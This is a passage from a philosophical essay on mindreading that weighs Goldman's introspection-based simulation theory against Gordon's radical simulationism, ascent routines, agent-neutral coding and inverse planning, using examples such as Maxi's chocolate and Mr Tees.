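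Michael accepts the parameters but denies that a person must introspect them. He cites Joëlle Proust's work on "epistemic feelings", such as the sense of being unsure, which lead a thinker to hesitate, look for more information or avoid a large bet. Animals that show no sign of attributing mental states have such feelings too. This partly helps Goldman, because his parameters could not explain mental concepts if they presupposed them. But a feeling of uncertainty might influence what people do, and what they say about their own minds, without their noticing it.

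Michael looks for evidence in betting experiments that Persaud and colleagues published in 2007. In one, people chose cards from several packs, some of which paid better than others, and bet on each choice. They said they were guessing but chose better than chance, so they must have had some kind of hunch. Yet they did not bet more when they had chosen well, which suggests that hunches people are unaware of do not affect their bets. Michael admits that this favours Goldman.

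In another condition, participants first rated each pack from −10 to +10 and said which one they would choose if they could have only one. Their bets matched their performance much better. Michael concludes that they became aware of their hunches by rating packs and predicting their own choices, not by introspection.

That reading is reasonable, but Goldman can offer another. Someone who rates a pack at +7 may do so because she has just noticed that she feels good about it, and the experiment does not rule this out. The experiment also concerns betting, which is not the same as attributing a state to someone. A person can bet cautiously without thinking of herself as unsure. Gertrude has to think of Sammy as despairing, and an unnoticed influence on her own behaviour doesn't explain how she can do that. Michael suggests that people report their states by expressing them, as when someone screams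 "that hurts". This seems hard to apply to Gertrude, who is reporting a despair that she does not have.

### Classifying a belief that nobody has

The case of Fido shows a further problem with Goldman's second stage. Anna's introspective mechanism classifies her imagined belief as a belief, but Anna does not believe that Fido enjoys watching television. If the mechanism cannot distinguish imagined beliefs from real ones, she should conclude that she believes it herself. If it can, it is unclear why it classifies this one as a belief and not as imagination.

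Goldman's best option is to say that imagined beliefs share with real ones whatever property the mechanism responds to, while something else marks them as imagined. Vision offers a precedent. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that visualising uses some of the same brain areas as seeing, and that patients who are unaware of the left half of what is in front of them also leave out the left half of scenes they imagine. Some other patients regularly mistake their visual images for things they see. So images are similar enough to perceptions to be mistaken for them, and most people have some way of telling the two apart.

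There is less evidence about belief. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft point out that imagined beliefs support the same inferences as real ones. Someone who imagines that Rome is in France, and knows that people in France speak French, can then imagine that people in Rome speak French. This shows that imagined beliefs behave like real ones in reasoning, but Goldman's mechanism responds to neural properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, there is little direct evidence that a single mechanism produces both imagined and real beliefs. Goldman's account therefore depends again on a neural resemblance that he has good reason to hope for but cannot yet demonstrate.

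Introspection, as commonly understood, gives knowledge only of what is currently going on in one's mind (see the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry "Introspection"). Anna has believed for years that penguins waddle, but most of the time she isn't thinking about penguins, so she must call the belief to mind before the mechanism can work on it. If she does this by asking herself whether penguins waddle, she is already doing what Evans described, and the dispute with Gordon is then about what remains to be done once she has answered.

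### Whether "believes" has one sense

Strawson requires that "believes" have the same sense when applied to oneself and to others. This requirement is harder for Goldman to meet than for theory-theorists, because he has to explain how a concept that Anna learned from her own states can apply to anyone else's.

Introspection alone cannot reveal what another person thinks or feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on introspection counts a process as introspective only if it yields knowledge of one's own mind and, at least directly, nobody else's. Discussing Goldman's 1989 account, the entry adds that when someone uses her own anger to work out that another person is angry, introspection contributes at most the discovery of her own anger.

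In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein attacked the reply that Anna simply means that Tom is in the same kind of state as she is. He compared it to explaining "it is five o'clock on the sun" by saying that it is the same time there as it is here when it is five o'clock here. This explains nothing unless we also say what would make it the same time on the sun.

Goldman's 1993 account is vulnerable to this objection. If the concept of belief is the concept of a state that feels a certain way to Anna, she needs some idea of what it would be for Tom to have that feeling, and her own case does not give her one. Goldman's 2006 account does better. A child who learns the word "gold" from her mother's ring means the same by it when she asks whether a stranger's watch is gold, because the word stands for a kind of metal, whichever sample she learned it from. If "belief" likewise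 stands for the kind of state that sets off Anna's introspective mechanism, then Tom believes something when he is in a state of that kind, whether or not anyone detects it. The account also passes Peacocke's test, since the same state of Anna's makes true both her own statement "I believe that penguins waddle" and someone else's statement about her, "She believes that penguins waddle".

Goldman's view still conflicts with Strawson's. It allows for a creature that detects its own beliefs but cannot attribute any to others. Carruthers looked for such a creature and did not find one. Strawson would say that it is not attributing beliefs to itself either. Goldman could concede that the creature has not mastered the concept of belief, but insist that it has the part from which mastery develops. This is a fair answer, but it means that the concept begins with introspection and something else has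 to complete it.

### Where the idea of a false belief comes from

Carruthers objected that a simulator must already be able to recognise a belief as a belief. It is unclear whether Goldman's second stage explains this ability or assumes it. Litmus paper turns red in acid without having the concept of an acid. Similarly, if a mechanism in Anna's head produced a signal in response to her beliefs, that signal would not be a concept of *belief* unless something further made it one.

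Someone who could recognise her own beliefs but didn't know that beliefs affect what people do would hardly understand what a belief is. Goldman can answer that simulation supplies this knowledge. When Anna imagines wanting the newspaper and believing that the shop sells it, she finds herself deciding to go in. She doesn't need a law connecting beliefs with actions, because she can work out the connection case by case.

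It is harder to explain how introspection could teach Anna that beliefs can be false. Her true and false beliefs need not differ in any neural property, since a belief may be false because of a fact about a cupboard in another room. Her introspective mechanism will classify both as beliefs without indicating that any of them could be false. She also won't find an example of a false belief among her present beliefs, because she takes all of them to be true.

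Simulation might supply the example. If Anna imagines that the chocolate is still in the box, though she knows it is in the cupboard, and classifies the imagined state as a belief, she can attribute to Maxi a belief she considers false. But Goldman says that she needs mental concepts to set up the simulation. To choose that premise for Maxi, she would first have to attribute the false belief to him, which is what she was supposed to learn from simulating him.

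In 2013, Goldman and Lucy Jordan discussed infants who seem sensitive to other people's mistakes long before they can answer questions about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Goldman and Jordan doubt that infants represent false beliefs. They suggest that the infant just imagines the world as it is from the other person's perspective. If the other person thinks a toy is in the green box, the infant imagines it there and makes no judgement about anyone's mind.

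Such an infant would have reached Goldman's first stage but not the other two. When she later began to classify her imagined states as beliefs, she could form her first thought about a false belief without circularity. But she would have chosen her premise, that the toy is in the green box, without using the concept of belief. Goldman could then no longer say that every simulator needs mental concepts twice. A simulator like her would need them only at the end, when she classifies her own state and attributes it to someone else.

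## Gordon's view that simulation needs no mental concepts

According to Gordon's radical simulationism, a simulator needs no mental concepts, even at the end of the simulation, when she represents the other person's state of mind. Gordon also claims in *‘Radical’ Simulationism* (1996) that people can grasp the concepts of mental states only because they can simulate others.

### Becoming Mr Tees

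Gordon uses the example of Mr Tees. Suppose Mr Tees has just missed his flight by five minutes, and Anna, who saw him run up to the gate, wonders how things are with him.

Anna could imagine that she herself has missed the flight. She is easy-going and has nowhere to be, so in her imagination she shrugs and looks for a café. She has then learned something about herself. To learn anything about Mr Tees, she would have to identify her reaction and infer that his is similar, which would be a poor inference if he is an anxious man on his way to a job interview.

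Or she could imagine being Mr Tees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Gordon co-wrote, this requires an "egocentric shift". Each of us has a mental map centred on ourselves, on which things are near or far, ours or someone else's. Anna moves the centre of her map to Mr Tees. "Here" now means the gate where he is standing, "my interview" means his interview, and "I" refers to him. She then takes on his worries and temperament, much as an actor becomes a character. When she thinks "I'll never get there by three", the thought is about Mr Tees.

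In the first exercise, Anna needs a further step because "I" refers to her throughout. In the second, she does not need that step, because whatever she thinks and feels within the pretence is, within the pretence, what Mr Tees thinks and feels. Gordon concludes that once the transformation is complete she is "already representing him as being in a certain state of mind". On this account, she does not need Goldman's stages of introspection and judgement.

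An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia entry calls this nonconceptual simulative representation. For example, someone might take on another person's facial expression and let it sway her prediction of what he will do, without identifying the emotion it expresses.

The shift also separates simulation from contagion. If panic spreads through the departure hall, Anna may come to feel just what Mr Tees feels, because he feels it, without representing anyone's state of mind. The neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese and his colleagues hold that when Lisa catches John's disgust, her disgust represents his. Gordon's account of Mr Tees gives a reason to require more for representation, because Lisa's disgust need not be centred on John.

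### The argument that simulating is not judging

Gary Fuller, Heal, Goldman and Pierre Jacob have all argued that a simulation cannot be an attribution. Their argument has three steps:

1. To attribute a mental state to someone is to represent him as being in it.
2. The only way to represent him as being in it is to judge that he is, and this judgement requires the concept of the state.
3. Simulating a state is not judging that someone is in it.

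Step 3 is hard to deny. While Anna is being Mr Tees, she thinks about the interview and the departures board, and she doesn't have to think that Mr Tees is panicking. The argument doesn't count against Goldman's own view, since he says only that simulations help to cause attributions.

In *What do mirror neurons contribute to human social cognition?*, Jacob disputes a claim that Gallese and his colleagues made in 2004, that mirroring gives us a "direct experiential grasp of the mind of others". Mirror neurons, first found in macaque monkeys, fire both when the animal performs an action such as grasping and when it sees another do so. Jacob replies that, unless behaviourism is true, being able to match someone's movement to one of your own is not enough to know what they have in mind, because knowing that requires forming a belief about their psychological state.

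Jacob (2009), in *The tuning-fork model of human social cognition*, cites a finding that makes the matching look less basic. Some mirror neurons fire when a monkey sees a hand reach behind a screen for an object that it knows is there, but not when the hand makes the same movement and the monkey knows there is nothing behind the screen. These cells must therefore respond to more than the movement. Jacob favours the view that mirroring results from an understanding of the action rather than producing it. On his account, the observer first represents the agent's intention, and the mirror neurons then compute which movements would carry it out. If so, mirroring cannot be the attribution of the intention, because it happens afterwards.

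This finding counts against Gallese more than against Gordon, whose account of Mr Tees does not depend on mirror neurons. A wider objection to the brain evidence also counts less against Gordon. Saxe (2009), in *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think*, accepts that people observing others co-opt the mechanisms behind their own mental states, which then produce matching states. But she finds no evidence that people base their attributions on those matching states. That is awkward for Goldman, who needs the first of his three stages to feed the other two. Gordon does not expect the matching state to feed a judgement, because he thinks it already represents the other person. He does need evidence that it changes what observers expect of the person they are watching, because a matching state that influenced nothing would only resemble the other person's state, not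 represent it.

### Whether every representation of a mind is a judgement

Gordon replies by rejecting step 2, because not every representation is a judgement. A street map represents the station as north of the river without making any judgement. An actor can portray King Lear as furious by raging, even if nobody in the play says that Lear is furious. Similarly, Anna might represent Mr Tees as panicking by going through the panic in pretence.

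These comparisons raise a worry, because maps have readers and the actor's audience knows what fury is. If Anna has to read her own simulation by recognising the panic in it, she needs the concept of panic after all. Gordon's best answer is that nobody has to read the simulation, because Anna's use of it makes it a representation. The shift makes the simulation about Mr Tees. It can be wrong, since he may be secretly relieved to have an excuse for missing the interview. It also guides how she treats him, as when she expects him to push towards the airline desk and steps out of his way.

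Part of the dispute is therefore about what "attribution" means. If it means judging that someone is in a mental state, then it requires mental concepts, and Gordon can agree. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia entry makes the same point about "mindreading" when it is defined as the application of mental concepts. The remaining question is factual, and concerns how much of our understanding of others happens without such judgements. Gordon thinks most of it does.

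It is also unclear how finely a simulation can distinguish mental states without concepts. Anna would step aside for an angry man too. To represent Mr Tees as panicking, and not just as someone to avoid, her state has to affect what she expects or does differently from the way simulated anger would, and in more than one kind of situation. For example, she might expect him to accept an absurdly expensive ticket or to forget his bag. It seems possible for a simulation to do this, because pretended panic and pretended anger would lead Anna to different pretended decisions. But she would need something more than the simulation to report the difference or reason about panic in general.

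Gordon also argues that simulation is more than an optional aid to those who have mental concepts. He holds that to represent something as having a mind, rather than as a mere object, is to represent it as another "I", whose place one might take in imagination. On this view, a person who could apply a theory of internal states but could never project herself into anyone would not be thinking about minds at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is doubtful that this has consequences for everyday prediction, since such a person might still explain and predict people's behaviour perfectly well. The argument therefore concerns what it is to think of something as a mind much more than how people get along with one another.

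### One set of facts for everyone

Turning oneself into Mr Tees seems to take a lot of effort, and we could hardly do the same for everyone we pass in the street. In his 2025 restatement, Gordon starts instead from the view that we usually don't need to transform ourselves, because other people are acting in the same world as we are.

Gordon's central idea is agent-neutral coding, in which the brain by default represents a fact once, for both oneself and others, and keeps separate representations for each only when something goes wrong. He compares this to video compression. Successive frames of a film are nearly identical, so it is efficient to treat each frame as a copy of the last and record only the changes. Similarly, the brain could interpret other people using its existing picture of the world and record only the exceptions.

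In *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, Gordon reaches this idea by asking what should happen to the inputs of our own planning when we interpret someone else. Imagine a stranger walking towards a puddle.

- We could suspend all our own inputs and start afresh. That would throw away the fact that there is a puddle ahead and the wish to stay dry, though it is a good bet that both apply to the stranger.
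- We could keep all our inputs and never change them. Then we could not make sense of anyone who differed from us.
- We could keep them and modify them as needed, which is the option Gordon adopts.

Gordon denies that the third option involves an inference from oneself to the other person, though it is easy to mistake it for one, such as "I believe there is a puddle, so she probably does too." The planning system needs the information that there is a puddle, but it can use this information without marking it as a fact for me or a fact for her, so there is no step in which I transfer a belief of mine to her.

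On Gordon's view, we explain actions by default with facts about the world. "She stepped aside because there was a puddle in the path" mentions no mental states. If someone says "because she believed there was a puddle", we suspect that there wasn't one, and Gordon takes this form to mark an exception. He points out that the first form is often more useful as well, because when we see someone running, we want to know whether there is something we should run from or something we might want to run to.

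The evidence from language is weaker than it looks. People leave out what they take for granted, so a speaker might represent the woman's belief without mentioning it. Saxe, a leading defender of the theory-based approach, told Gordon in 2020 that she agrees that everyday explanations rely mostly on facts, and that mental states come in as corrections. So putting facts first does not by itself favour simulation. Gordon answers that only simulation makes the sharing automatic, because a single planning system with a single set of inputs serves both purposes. A theory would need an extra assumption, such as "other people generally know what I know". That assumption would be easy to add, though, and Gordon's only objection to it here is that it is extra.

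People don't project all of their own mental states onto others. Anna's toothache is a reason for her to see a dentist, but the stranger probably doesn't have a toothache too. Gordon suggests that infants acquire "export prohibitions" on pains, hunger and other bodily sensations. Intentions must also be assigned to someone, since a person who lost track of which intentions were hers would be in serious trouble. Marc Jeannerod and Elisabeth Pacherie argue that the brain first represents intentions without assigning them to anyone and needs further information to do so. People with schizophrenia often assign intentions to the wrong person. Gordon thinks beliefs normally don't need to be assigned to anyone.

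Other differences come from people's positions. A bear coming towards Anna frightens her much more than it frightens someone watching from a distant hill. She can allow for this by shifting her viewpoint to the hill, without supposing that the watcher is unusually calm. Gordon extends the point to social positions such as waiter and diner. He accepts that the whole strategy suits small groups whose members share their surroundings and customs, and that understanding people from a very different culture would take many corrections.

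### How "mine" and "yours" come apart

A man looking at his phone walks straight into a deep puddle in broad daylight. This surprises an observer, because a planner who used all the facts would have gone round it. She can remove the surprise by leaving the puddle out of the inputs she uses to simulate him, while still using it to plan her own next steps. The separation between mine and yours begins with this difference in inputs.

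Gordon builds his account of knowledge, ignorance and belief out of such changes.

| What the observer represents | What her system does |
|---|---|
| He knows the fact | Leaves it connected |
| He is ignorant of the fact | Disconnects it |
| He has a false belief | Disconnects the fact and adds an "as if" fact |
| He has a true belief for the wrong reason | Adds an "as if" fact that happens to match the real one |

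The last row covers someone who reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right. He acts as if he knew the time, but he would act the same way an hour later.

In Gordon's account, we grant other people knowledge by default, and attributing belief takes extra work. Philosophers have traditionally treated knowledge as an achievement that demands more than belief. Gordon uses his account to explain a pattern that Jonathan Phillips and colleagues described in 2021: non-human primates, young children and some people with cognitive impairments can attribute knowledge but not belief, and no group shows the reverse. His account also fits Johannes Roessler and Josef Perner's view that young children explain actions by the facts of the situation, and that adults do the same until such explanations fail.

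But doing nothing is a strange way to attribute knowledge. By Gordon's account, a child who cannot yet disconnect any facts attributes everything she knows to everyone. It would be more natural to say that she has not yet considered what anyone knows. A connection that cannot be broken carries no information, so leaving a fact connected can represent knowledge only in a system that could have disconnected it. The capacities to represent knowledge and ignorance should therefore develop together. Gordon can accept this, since he writes of "toggling" between the two. He can still say that both develop before the capacity to represent false beliefs, which also requires the "as if" fact.

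The example of the man with the phone also shows how an observer might choose which facts to disconnect without using the concept of seeing. The observer's system could use the man's behaviour as the cue, disconnecting one fact after another until the behaviour was no longer surprising. Maxi has not done anything yet, so Gordon relies on his absence as the cue, which would mislead a child if Maxi had been watching through the window.

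A theory-theorist may also suspect that an "as if" fact is a belief under another name. It belongs to a particular person, it can be false, and it combines with his goals to yield predictions about what he will do. Lewis's method would define belief by these same features. Gordon can reply that the observer is thinking about the treasure and where it is, and does not classify anything as a belief. This repeats the disagreement about Mr Tees, but in this case there is something further to check.

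Gordon's scheme allows an observer to recognise her own ignorance, because there may be facts that her planning does not yet take into account. But mastering the concept of belief also requires her to recognise that she can be wrong. She uses "as if" facts only for other people, and treats whatever she plans from herself as simply true. She could therefore become very good at predicting people with false beliefs without realising that her own beliefs might be false. Agent-neutral coding may explain how we manage without the concept of belief much of the time, but it does not provide the concept.

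### Inferring a goal by planning backwards

An observer often has to work out what the other person wants. Gordon explains how she does this by adapting a proposal from Chris Baker, Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum called inverse planning. Inverse planning starts with an action and looks for the goal that would most probably have led to it, the reverse of ordinary planning, which goes from a goal to an action.

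Say that Tom is walking along a path. The station is straight ahead and a newspaper kiosk is off to the left. Before he does anything, Anna thinks it 70 per cent likely that he is going to the station and 30 per cent likely that he is going to the kiosk. Then he steps to the left. Bayes's rule tells her how to revise her estimate:

P(kiosk | left) = P(left | kiosk) × P(kiosk) ÷ [P(left | kiosk) × P(kiosk) + P(left | station) × P(station)]

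The likelihoods, P(left | kiosk) and P(left | station), are the probabilities of the step given each goal. Suppose someone going to the kiosk would step left here nine times in ten, and someone going to the station one time in ten. Then the probability that Tom is going to the kiosk is 0.9 × 0.3 ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 ÷ 0.34, or about 79 per cent.

The goal Anna infers can depend on whether she includes a single fact in her simulation of Tom. If there is a puddle on the path ahead of him, people on their way to the station will also tend to step aside, say eight times in ten. The probability of the kiosk becomes 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.27 ÷ 0.83, or about 33 per cent, and the station is again the better guess. If Anna then notices that Tom is absorbed in his phone and leaves the puddle out of her simulation of him, the likelihood that he would step aside on his way to the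 station falls back to one in ten, and the probability of the kiosk returns to 79 per cent.

The formula doesn't specify where the likelihoods come from. On the theory reading, which Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum intended, Anna's brain contains a causal theory of rational action. The theory represents Tom as wanting to reach the station and stay dry, and as knowing about the puddle, and her brain uses it to calculate how likely he is to step aside. On the simulation reading, her brain gives its own planning system the goal of reaching the station, with the puddle in place, and finds out how readily that system plans to step aside. Gordon calls the first procedure "plan-theorizing" and thinks only the second should be called inverse planning. He reports that Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum accept that a simulation account would fit their data just as well.

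He has several reasons for preferring it. The planning system already exists, so the brain can use it without also storing a theory of planning. Observing a movement can also interfere with making one, especially when the observed movement has a visible goal, which suggests that the two activities compete for the same resources. However, the competition might arise in controlling the movement, after the planning is over.

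Gordon also appeals to vision. Many researchers think of seeing as "inverse graphics", in which the brain looks for the scene that would have produced the image it receives. He argues that the brain does this by generating possible images, not by consulting a theory of how to generate them, and that understanding actions should work the same way. But light bounces off objects outside the head, so the visual system cannot run that process backwards and has to use some internal model of it. The comparison therefore supports the theory reading at least as much as it supports Gordon's. Planning differs from vision because the observer has a process of the same kind as the one she is trying to understand. This is a reason to expect economy, which was Gordon's first argument.

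The two readings make different predictions about Anna. Suppose she buys waterproof boots and stops caring about puddles. If she gets the likelihoods from her own planning, she should become less inclined to expect Tom to avoid the puddle, unless she corrects for the boots. If she gets them from a theory of people in general, the boots should make no difference. People do make self-centred errors like this, but a theory that included the assumption "others are like me" could also produce them.

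The readings also differ over mental concepts. The theory of rational action is about what people want and believe, whereas a planning system deals with stations, kiosks and puddles. To that extent, the simulation reading fits Gordon's view. But a planning system only turns a goal into an action. Something else has to give it the station and then the kiosk as possible goals, compare the results with what Tom did, and keep the best match separate from Anna's own destination. This requires a way to mark a destination as Tom's, which takes less than the concept of a goal.

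## Whether belief can be reported without the concept of belief

Anna may only need to simulate Mr Tees to know how to treat him. But people also say what they and others believe, and Gordon holds that they can start doing this too before they have the concept of belief.

Gordon's account begins with questions about oneself. Suppose someone asks Anna whether she believes Neptune has rings. On Goldman's account, as Davies presents it, she looks inwards and detects the belief. Gordon says she simply asks herself whether Neptune has rings. If her answer is yes, she reports that she believes it. Gordon calls this an ascent routine, because it takes her from a statement about the world up to a statement about her own mind.

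The idea comes from Evans's rule that anyone entitled to assert that p is also entitled to assert "I believe that p". The rule is reliable because sincere speakers believe what they are ready to assert. To follow it, Anna needs to know about planets but doesn't need to know anything about minds.

She has to answer from what she already thinks. If she looked Neptune up in an encyclopedia first, her "yes" would show what she believes after reading, but the question was what she believed before. A restriction like this is presumably one of the "certain constraints" that Gordon (2007) places on the procedure in *Ascent routines for propositional attitudes*.

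Gordon accepts Evans's warning that a speaker can follow the rule without understanding what she says. Someone who mechanically puts "I believe that" in front of her assertions, as a language model might, makes what he calls an uncomprehending ascription. A comprehending ascription uses the same words, but the speaker understands that her belief could be false.

### Asserting things in someone else's place

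Gordon extends the routine to other people by combining it with simulation. To ascribe a belief to someone is to assert what he believes within a simulation of him. For Maxi, it works like this:

1. Anna imagines being Maxi, who put his chocolate in the box and went out to play.
2. Within the pretence, she asks where the chocolate is. She doesn't ask where Maxi thinks it is.
3. She answers that it is in the box.
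4. Because she gave this answer in Maxi's place, she attaches it to him and says "Maxi believes that the chocolate is in the box."

In *Simulation Theory With or Without Introspection*, Michael describes the addition in step 4 as a sort of tag that marks the assertion as Maxi's and not Anna's. Anna needs the tag because she knows the chocolate is in the cupboard and would otherwise contradict herself. But she could use it correctly while understanding only whose assertion it marks.

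Gordon's rule describes what Anna does when she ascribes a belief, but doesn't specify when her ascription is true. Davies points out that this is why the unreliability of simulation doesn't trouble Gordon. It did trouble Goldman, who argued in 1989 that simulation goes wrong too often for "Maxi believes this" to amount to "Anna would ascribe this belief to Maxi by simulating him". If Maxi was watching through the window when his mother moved the chocolate, Anna has followed Gordon's rule perfectly and still said something false. Gordon can accept this, because he is describing how people ascribe beliefs. But those people also correct one another, and anyone who tells Anna that she is wrong about Maxi is using a standard that isn't part of the rule.

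### Hope, despair and the Yankees

Goldman's main criticism of the ascent routine is that it covers few attitudes besides belief. Anna can find out whether she believes that it will rain by asking whether it will rain, but she can't find out whether she hopes so that way. Carruthers made the same complaint about intending and fearing.

The problem also affects what people say about others. When Sammy says in despair that the Yankees will win, Gertrude can repeat his assertion within a simulation of him. This tells her what Sammy thinks will happen, but she would have repeated the same words if he had been hopeful or merely predicting. Michael objects that the routine explains how people reuse an attitude's content when they ascribe it, but not how they identify which attitude it is.

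Gordon replied in 2007 that the criticism depends on an unstated and unnecessary assumption about how ascent routines work. Without that assumption, he says, an algorithm can find a corresponding "lower level utterance" for any attitude. The speaker ascribes the attitude to herself by reusing the process that produces this utterance.

Requests and wishes illustrate how someone could report a mental state without having the concept of it. A child who wants milk can say "Milk!" before she can say "I want milk", and someone who hopes for rain can say "Let it rain!" Neither utterance states a fact or refers to the speaker's mind. If the child learns to say "I want milk" when she would have said "Milk!", her wanting prompts the new words just as it prompted the old one, and she does not first have to recognise it as wanting.

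Focusing on the process behind a remark, rather than its words, also helps distinguish Anna, who intends to go to the party, from her sister, who merely expects to. Goldman's three parameters did not easily separate these cases. Both sisters might say "I'll be there on Saturday," Anna because she has decided to go and her sister because she expects their parents to make her. If different processes produced the two remarks, Anna could learn to say "I intend to" after the first kind and "I expect to" after the second.

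Goldman would ask how Anna comes to attach the right verb. Something in her must respond differently to deciding and to predicting, and he could say that this is all he means by an introspective mechanism. But a person can respond to a state without classifying it. People blush when they are embarrassed and not when they are bored, yet a blush does not classify embarrassment. Anna's statement that she intends to go differs from a blush, because she can reason from it and argue with someone who denies it. Gordon explains well how she could produce the right words without introspection, but he still needs to explain more fully how she understands them.

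### Expressing a state without inspecting it

Michael tries to combine the two views. He treats the ascent routine as a form of expressivism, a view he traces to Wittgenstein. Expressivism holds that people ascribe states to themselves by expressing them. Someone who cautiously says "I believe Stockholm is larger than Oslo" expresses her uncertainty. Her words come from that state as a facial expression would, without her trying to detect it. Michael is willing to call this introspection, because nobody else has this kind of access to her states, but he denies that it resembles perception.

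Gertrude has no despair of her own to express, but Michael answers that she mirrors Sammy's. If seeing his dismay produces a similar feeling in her, the thought of champagne will repel her while she simulates him, and she will expect him to refuse a glass. She can make this prediction without identifying the feeling. She could even report his state by exclaiming in his place, "Oh no, the Yankees will win", and attaching the exclamation to Sammy. This would be a natural extension of Gordon's rule for belief.

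The proposal works only if the mirrored feeling affects what Gertrude expects. Michael cites a review by Bastiaansen and colleagues (2009) and says such mirroring seems necessary for understanding other people's emotions and intentions. Saxe's doubt applies here, since a feeling that merely accompanies Gertrude's judgement would not support Michael's account. Even if mirroring explains her predictions, it does not explain what she means by "despair" when she talks about people she has never seen.

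Michael also relies on betting experiments by Persaud and colleagues, in which card players bet much more sensibly on their hunches when they had first rated the packs and predicted their own choices. The experiments also tested blindsight, in which people with damage to the brain's visual areas can guess correctly about things they say they cannot see. In that test too, unnoticed hunches improved people's guesses but not their bets.

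The card players' improvement supports Gordon's view more than Michael notices. "How likely is this pack to pay?" is a question about cards. If answering it made the players aware of their hunches, they learned something about their own minds by considering the world, as in an ascent routine. But they also had to predict their own choices, which may have caused the improvement. A better test would compare players who only rate the packs with players who are told to attend to how confident they feel. If rating the packs helped just as much, Goldman would have less reason to say that the players had to look inwards.

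### Beliefs inside conditionals

Heal raised a different objection, about ascriptions that are only part of a sentence. Someone who says "If Mary believes that the shop is shut, she will go home" is not claiming that Mary believes it, and so is not asserting, in Mary's place, that the shop is shut. If Gordon explains "Mary believes that the shop is shut" only as a way of making such an assertion, he has not explained what those words mean after "if".

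Gordon cannot say that "Mary believes that the shop is shut" means something different inside a conditional. Suppose Tom accepts that if Mary believes that the shop is shut, she will go home, and then learns that she does believe it. He can conclude that she will go home only if the sentence means the same on its own as it does in the conditional. This is easy to explain if the sentence states something true or false about Mary, but Davies reports that Gordon does not give belief ascriptions truth conditions of this sort.

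Gordon answers that Tom can evaluate the conditional by simulating Mary and supposing, rather than asserting, within the simulation that the shop is shut. Tom then "decides" what to do, adjusting for her motives, and accepts the conditional if he decides to go home. This works well when the second half of the sentence reports something Mary would do. It does not work for "If Mary believes that the shop is shut, someone has lied to her", because whether someone has lied is not something Mary decides. Gordon acknowledges that his answer does not cover every case. "Somebody in this queue believes that the shop is shut" is also awkward for him, since it gives Tom no particular person to simulate.

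Davies thinks Gordon can take some encouragement from metaphor. Someone who says "Metaphorically, Juliet is the sun" is not straightforwardly asserting that Juliet is the sun. According to the philosopher Donald Davidson, that is still the only proposition involved, and the speaker is doing something less familiar with it. Similarly, someone who says "Mary believes that the shop is shut" might be asserting, within a simulation, that the shop is shut. "Metaphorically, Juliet is the sun" can clearly come after "if", and whatever explains this might also explain how belief ascriptions can.

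But this gives Gordon only a reason to hope for an explanation, and it depends on Davidson's theory of metaphor. An opponent can reply that because metaphors make sense after "if", they must have contents of their own that can be true or false, so Davidson is wrong. Davies claims only that the problem isn't obviously insoluble.

### "Ouch" and the penguins

Even if Gordon can explain the conditionals, Davies sees a further difficulty with the claim that "believes" has one sense. He asks us to imagine someone who says that "I am in pain" amounts to "Ouch", and that "He is in pain" amounts to saying "Ouch" within a simulation of him. This theory does not meet Strawson's requirement, although it treats the two cases alike, as Strawson seems to have wanted. His requirement was about predicates, expressions that combine with a name to make a sentence that is true or false. "Ouch" is neither true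 nor false and does not describe anyone, so on this theory "is in pain" is not a predicate.

Someone who could not tell "Anna believes that penguins waddle" apart from "Penguins waddle" would not be attributing a belief to Anna. The first sentence depends on Anna and the second on the birds, so the second was already true before Anna was born, when the first was not. This is also a problem for a theory on which "I believe that penguins waddle" amounts to "Penguins waddle", and "She believes that penguins waddle" amounts to saying "Penguins waddle" within a simulation of her.

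Davies says that Gordon does not hold this "Ouch" theory, because Gordon insists that ascriptions made with comprehension separate a person's beliefs from the facts. But Gordon explains what we do when we talk about beliefs, not what it takes to possess the concept of belief. Davies sketches a possible simulationist account of possessing it. In the first person, someone judges "I believe that p" when she consciously believes that p. In the third person, judging "Maxi believes that p" commits her to the claim that if she simulated Maxi, she would believe that p within the simulation.

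On this account, Anna's judgement about Maxi makes a claim that can turn out wrong. But if Anna is poor at imagining being Maxi, she may not arrive at the belief that p even though Maxi holds it. Her commitment would then be unmet although her judgement was true. Davies suggests appealing to an ideal simulation instead of Anna's own. This solves the problem more or less by stipulation, and he leaves open whether it yields a distinctive account of the concept of belief. It is hard to say what makes a simulation ideal. If an ideal simulation is one that ends in the belief Maxi really has, then we are using the notion of Maxi's belief to explain ideal simulation, rather than the reverse.

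### How a speaker could come to mean it

Gordon therefore needs an account of how someone who merely says "I believe" comes to understand that her belief could be false. In a passage that Ben Bayer quotes in *Deflationary Naturalism About Belief*, Gordon says the speaker must simulate another person for whom the facts are different "and then, from the alien perspective, simulate herself".

For example, Anna knows that the chocolate is in the cupboard. She imagines being Maxi, for whom it is in the box. Still in Maxi's place, she watches Anna walk to the cupboard to get the chocolate. From his position, this looks like a mistake. To make sense of it, she has to simulate Anna from Maxi's position, and in this second simulation the chocolate is in the cupboard. So she says, as Maxi, "Anna believes that it is in the cupboard." She has now ascribed to herself a belief she really holds, from a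 position in which it is false. This would supply what was missing from Gordon's agent-neutral coding, in which an observer treated only other people as acting on "as if" facts.

Paul Bernier objected in 2002, as Bayer reports, that Gordon's rule does not distinguish belief from pretence. Suppose Maxi knows that the box is empty and is pretending to find chocolate in it. A child who takes his place in the game will also say "The chocolate is in the box." By Gordon's rule, she has ascribed to him a belief he doesn't have. According to Bernier, beliefs are meant to describe a single objective reality, and a belief is false when it fails to do so. Pretence is not meant to describe that reality, so it cannot fail in this way. In a 1994 study by Josef Perner and colleagues, most three-year-olds could tell knowledge from pretence, but not pretence from false belief.

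Gordon could reply that the two simulations continue differently. If the child simulates Maxi sincerely looking for his chocolate, he will be disappointed to find the box empty. If she simulates him playing, he won't be, and the game can go on. She knows from her own play how acting on something she takes for a fact differs from acting on something she has made up, so she can treat the two cases differently without the concept of belief. But she might still regard Maxi's sincere claim as correct for Maxi and her own as correct for her, without seeing that one of them must be wrong.

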